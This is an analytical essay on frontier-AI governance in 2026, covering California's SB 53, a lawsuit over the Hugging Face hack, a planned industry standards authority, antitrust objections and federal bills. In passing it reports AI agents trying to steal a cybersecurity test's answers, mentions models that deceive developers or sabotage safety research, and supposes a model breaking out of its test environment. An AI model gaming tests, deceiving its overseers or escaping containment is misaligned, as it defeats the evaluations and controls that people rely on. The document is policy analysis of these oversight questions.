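About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

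OpenAI denied the charge. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had found no such ability but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

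The dispute shows how much a company gains from writing its own rules and being the first to interpret them. A court might read an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but California appears to have announced no enforcement action over the release, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by rewriting one sentence before the launch and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a similar point, calling the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

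### The hack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face hack was a more serious test of SB 53. Mission Local reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. But a state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. The law covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

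Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public learned about the hack because OpenAI disclosed it and let in investigators from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, terms that an auditor with legal powers could have refused.

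California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. The reported claims rest on older, more general laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that its promises about safety were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as saying that the hack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had found.

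The fines Bonta wants are small. They are $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and would total $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once. His other demands could cost OpenAI far more. He wants the court to make the company monitor its models and test them in secure environments. He also wants it to surrender any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

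If Bonta wins, OpenAI will have to follow court-ordered safeguards that its competitors can ignore. That would give it more reason to want the amendment it requested in August, which would require all of the companies to monitor their models during training.

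## The planned AI standards authority and the dispute over federal law

During 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asked for a federal law, a national standards body, or both. Either could bind OpenAI and its competitors. By late September the leaders had neither, and their companies were planning to set up a standards body themselves.

### What the company leaders proposed

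In June, OpenAI published its blueprint for overseeing frontier AI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the blueprint as a call for a lasting US framework and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not stop a company from releasing a model. It adds that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

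Eight days later Anthropic published a plan that would give the government that power. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to airliners, which cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved them. A qualified outsider would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a release or reverse it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported only disclosure laws until then because nobody knew what tests to require. He now thought the risks were clear, and cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

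In July Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. It would test the most powerful models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and testing would later become a requirement. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top engineers and a lot of computing power. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted a US-led standard-setting forum, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

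The three companies were already discussing a joint body when Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, but warned that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general idea.

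At first the companies wanted the federal government to oversee their standards body. The White House told them to reach an industry consensus before it got involved. According to press reports summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. On September 24 The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without the government.

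They kept asking for a law. On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible federal legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. It might also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

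### What the authority would do

The founders tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The most detailed public summary is Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which draws on The Information's report. The authority would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also set the qualifications for independent auditors and spell out what AI companies' voluntary promises require in practice.

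The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and that the authority should run additional tests. The group had considered people from both parties for the top jobs, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as chair, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, as chief executive. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser.

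The authority's guidelines could supply the audit standards that the White House Accord lacks, but they might not be ready by December 31, when the accord's signatories must have hired their auditors. The founders hoped to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and in early December they had not publicly confirmed a launch.

They also had not explained how the authority would enforce its standards. The public reports do not mention fines or other penalties. They also omit how members would vote, how the founders would share the costs, whether smaller developers could join on equal terms, and what a company would lose by leaving. These details matter more than the choice of chair. The accountants' Public Oversight Board also had distinguished members, but it could not get documents from the largest firms.

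### If a founder failed its tests

Suppose the authority finds that a new OpenAI model can break out of its test environment. Fixing the model would take six weeks and cost OpenAI $600 million in lost profit. If leaving the authority would cost only $50 million, from losing customers who require membership, OpenAI would lose less money by leaving and releasing the model. The authority could get OpenAI to fix the model only if leaving cost more than $600 million.

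The founders could set a larger financial penalty by contract. Each might deposit $1 billion with a bank and agree to lose it for releasing a model that had failed testing. That penalty would outweigh the profit from an early release, and no legislature would have to act. But a court might treat the contract as an agreement among competitors to punish one another, so the founders would want legal advice before signing. They could also seek outside help. An insurer might refuse to cover a company that left, or federal agencies might buy AI services only from members.

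Publishing the result would be easier. Customers and prosecutors would then know about a failed test even if the company resigned from the authority. If OpenAI released the failed model anyway and it hacked another company, the victim's lawyers would have evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. For that reason, the founders may not want the authority to publish its findings.

Voting would be difficult with so few members. Anthropic and Google might win customers if they could vote to delay OpenAI's model, so OpenAI would have reason to distrust their judgement. Giving each founder a veto would remove that worry but would let any of them block a finding against itself. Independent directors would be a better solution, as long as the founders could not cut off the authority's funding. If three founders paid equal shares and one left, the authority would lose a third of its budget.

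### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

The charge rests on a serious argument. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an agreement to improve their models more slowly would leave subscribers with a worse product for the same price, much as an agreement among carmakers to delay safer or faster cars would. The founders could also design tests that only a company with enormous computing power could run. The steel producers used a safety standard to shut out competitors in this way when they packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code.

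A lawsuit has already raised the first concern. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives' public praise for one essay is weak evidence of that.

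Gomez's charge fits some of the companies' proposals better than others. The authority would reportedly deal with testing, auditors and incident reports, none of which requires its members to delay anything together. Amodei wants companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which is much closer to a restriction on output. Cohere has its own interest in the dispute, since it would have to compete under standards its larger competitors wrote. That interest does not make Gomez wrong, and the authority's founders could answer part of his complaint by giving smaller developers a real share in the drafting.

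The companies' wish for legal protection has made critics more suspicious. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

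Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern.

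Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So the officials are probably right about most of the authority's work, and Amodei is probably right that a joint slowdown would be legally risky. A statutory waiting period would avoid that risk because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

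### Supervised self-regulation and licensed verifiers

Thomas proposes that AI companies regulate each other under public supervision. If the law required every frontier developer to belong to the authority, OpenAI could not escape the consequences of a failed test by resigning. The authority could draw on the companies' expertise and pay salaries that a government agency could not match. A public supervisor could reject weak rules.

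A copy of FINRA might still work badly in this industry. Most of FINRA's members have little influence over it, but an authority for frontier AI might have only five or six members. Each would provide a large part of its budget and compete directly with any other member under investigation. The agency supervising the authority would need enough technical staff to challenge the members, which would reduce the savings from leaving the work to industry. Congress would also have to give that agency enough control over the authority to satisfy the courts that have questioned FINRA's powers.

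Another group of proposals would let several private verifiers compete. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. Governments would set the desired results and license private regulators to achieve them, and each company would have to buy the services of one. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers that submitted to a licensed private body would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

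Competition could give verifiers a reason to find better and cheaper tests, and the government would not have to work out every technical detail. But a developer that chooses and pays its verifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one. The accountants had the same problem with peer review. Licensing verifiers solves this problem only if the government regularly checks their work and is prepared to put bad ones out of business. Protection from lawsuits adds another risk, because a certified developer would have less to lose from an accident its verifier failed to foresee.

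Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI, would rely more on liability. He has proposed holding developers strictly liable for certain harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, and requiring developers to carry insurance. Because an insurer would pay for some of the damage from an accident, it would have a better reason than a paid verifier to look for problems. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer, which charges badly run plants more, is an encouraging precedent.

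Insurers would find the risk much harder to price for AI. If a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected cost is $10 million a year. If the chance is one in 50, the expected cost is $200 million. Insurers have no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate the odds, and the worst accidents could cost more than they could pay. Insurance therefore seems better suited to hacks and other moderate losses than to the catastrophes that worry Amodei most.

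Amodei opposes weakening liability. In passages of his November essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi, he argues that a company should remain responsible for harm caused by its carelessness even if it has complied with every AI regulation. This position has a downside for Anthropic, since companies that bargain for new rules often want protection from lawsuits in return.

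### Public standards, or no new rules

Many critics would bar the companies from writing the standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but asks why the company winning that race should decide how fast it goes. The best argument for public standards is that setting them is only partly a technical question. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk everyone else should accept.

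Governments can also do some of the technical work. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, it let Britain's AI Security Institute examine the model. According to CEPA, the institute published an evaluation within a week, warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. This weakens the argument that only companies have enough expertise, although the institute still depended on Anthropic for access.

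Public rules can be weak too. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could make them hard to game. He cites Anthropic, which he says wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and uses a separate safety policy for itself. Testing is also weak unless somebody can act on the results. Other critics think regulating superhuman AI would not be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superhuman AI.

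Some opponents of new rules think the danger is exaggerated. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that predictions of human extinction have no scientific basis. Others object to the cost of compliance. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs more easily than small ones. Thierer likewise told Congress, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, that complicated rules favour companies with the resources to handle the paperwork.

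Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. Legislators can largely remove this burden on small companies by exempting them, as California did. But Sacks is also worried about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves, which some safety advocates consider dangerous because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Exempting these models protects small companies but leaves that danger to other laws.

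### The bills in Congress

The dispute over federal law began with an attempt to stop states from regulating AI without setting federal rules instead. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

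It also discouraged states directly. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died there after passing a House committee without dissent.

In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require regular audits of leading developers and, in exchange, bar states from regulating AI development for three years. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

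Few groups liked both halves of the bargain. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. LawAI, the institute Weil is affiliated with, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, though it wanted changes.

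Obernolte and Trahan took the core of the draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill uses the same computing threshold as California's law and also leaves large developers to write their own safety frameworks. It adds an annual outside audit. About five of the largest companies would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously, a requirement that borrows from the regulatory markets idea.

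| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (July) | Trahan's rewrite (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside checks** | Audits twice a year for leading developers | Annual audits for large developers; continuous assessment for the largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Covers more incidents |
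| **State laws** | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Displaces only weaker state laws |
| **Status in early December** | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act | Before the House | Outline published, full text not released |

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that the developer used only internally. Neither Anthropic's reviewers nor any American state can stop such a model today. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the government could renew the final order only by finding a new risk. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

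This power would be useful in an emergency, but the Commerce Department might not learn about one in time. The bill requires only the verifiers of the largest companies to refer urgent dangers to the secretary. It gives the department no power to demand documents when a company reports an incident, and no money for the new office that would run the scheme. Investigators of the Hugging Face hack had to accept OpenAI's terms, and federal officials might have had to do the same under this bill.

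The bill as introduced would override the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal law a "floor" instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she might proceed without him.

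A federal law's benefit to companies would depend on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. If Congress set a ceiling, a developer that now follows three state laws could follow one federal law instead. With a floor, it would have to follow the federal law and any stricter state law. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants a single standard because conflicting rules could drive small services out of some states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he would prefer Congress to match the strongest state laws. His plan would give companies most of the uniformity they want without banning state action.

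Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the practical difficulty of deciding whether a state law is "more protective". An Illinois rule, for example, might require a more thorough audit but allow more time for incident reports. LawAI suggests that Congress displace narrow categories of state law gradually, as problems appear. It argues that the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies this way. Companies would have to tolerate some inconsistency for years, but Congress would be less likely to abolish a state rule before knowing what should replace it.

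Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If all of them supported Trahan's bill, they would still need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The floor makes it easier for Democrats to support the bill, but it removes the part the White House most wanted. A strict federal law therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, perhaps after a serious accident.

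### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies' political spending does not always match their leaders' statements. Brockman was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports a single national framework for AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but the campaign against Bores is hard to reconcile with the limits on AI that he and Altman proposed in November 2026, which would restrict developers far more than the New York law does. Brockman may have changed his mind in between, as others in the industry did after the summer's incidents.

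Anthropic's spending is more consistent with its leaders' statements. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's policy proposals. He had publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws, and in November 2026 he wrote that any federal bill should mainly set minimum standards. A company could still fund the campaign for a law in the hope of influencing its details.

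Google can leave some of the opposition to CCIA, a trade group it belongs to. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA also claims that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. A trade group's members may not all share its position, but Hassabis's support for international controls on AI would be more persuasive if Google asked CCIA to support a federal floor.

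### Did the companies want a law to bind one another?

Amodei's reason matches the two-firm example. He worries that competition pushes developers to neglect safety, and Ya Libnan quotes his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Any company could say that, but Anthropic's conduct offers some support, since it is already trying a 14-day version of the waiting period it suggests for a law. A company would behave this way if it thought a long wait was worthwhile but could not wait that long unless its competitors did too.

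Anthropic might also gain from slowing everyone down, since a company in the lead has more to fear from a competitor's next breakthrough. But the waiting period would probably set the leader back most, because the company with the best model gets the most help from its model in building the next one. Anthropic's opposition to broad preemption and to protection from lawsuits is further evidence that it wants more than a law that is easy to comply with. Its planned share sale gives it another motive, as investors may pay more for a company that regulators trust.

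OpenAI's case is less clear. The evaluator in its June blueprint could not block a model, so the plan would have done little to restrain a reckless competitor. The company asked California for stricter rules only after the Hugging Face hack. By November it wanted limits that could bind everyone, but by then it had the most to gain of any developer from showing that the problem was not unique to it.

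None of the AI companies had first tried seriously to discipline the others. NERC and the investment bankers already had detailed rules when they asked for a law, but they had lost the power to enforce them or had never had it. The AI companies asked for a law before their main association had any such rules. They expected a private agreement to fail, which was reasonable because a developer would lose little by leaving one, but they had not tested that expectation with an agreement that included a large deposit or a promise to publish failed results.

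They turned to a private authority in September only after the plan for federal oversight had stalled, so the move does not mean that their earlier requests were insincere. The investment bankers also kept a private organisation going after 1935 in the hope that a law would follow. Amodei was still asking for legislation two months after the plan for the authority became public, and he wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

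But the authority could help forestall a law, whatever its founders intend. When they planned it, Congress was unlikely to pass a strict law. If they launch it in early 2027, a Democratic Congress will be considering Trahan's bill, and opponents could argue that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Legislators may find that persuasive, as officials did in the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes.

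The founders may also ask Congress to treat membership of the authority as proof that a company has complied with federal law, much as OpenAI asked California to accept its signature on the European code. That would discourage members from leaving and give the authority some of the power it lacks. It would also protect members from the government if the authority's tests were easy to pass, so before agreeing, Congress would need to let a public agency reject the tests.
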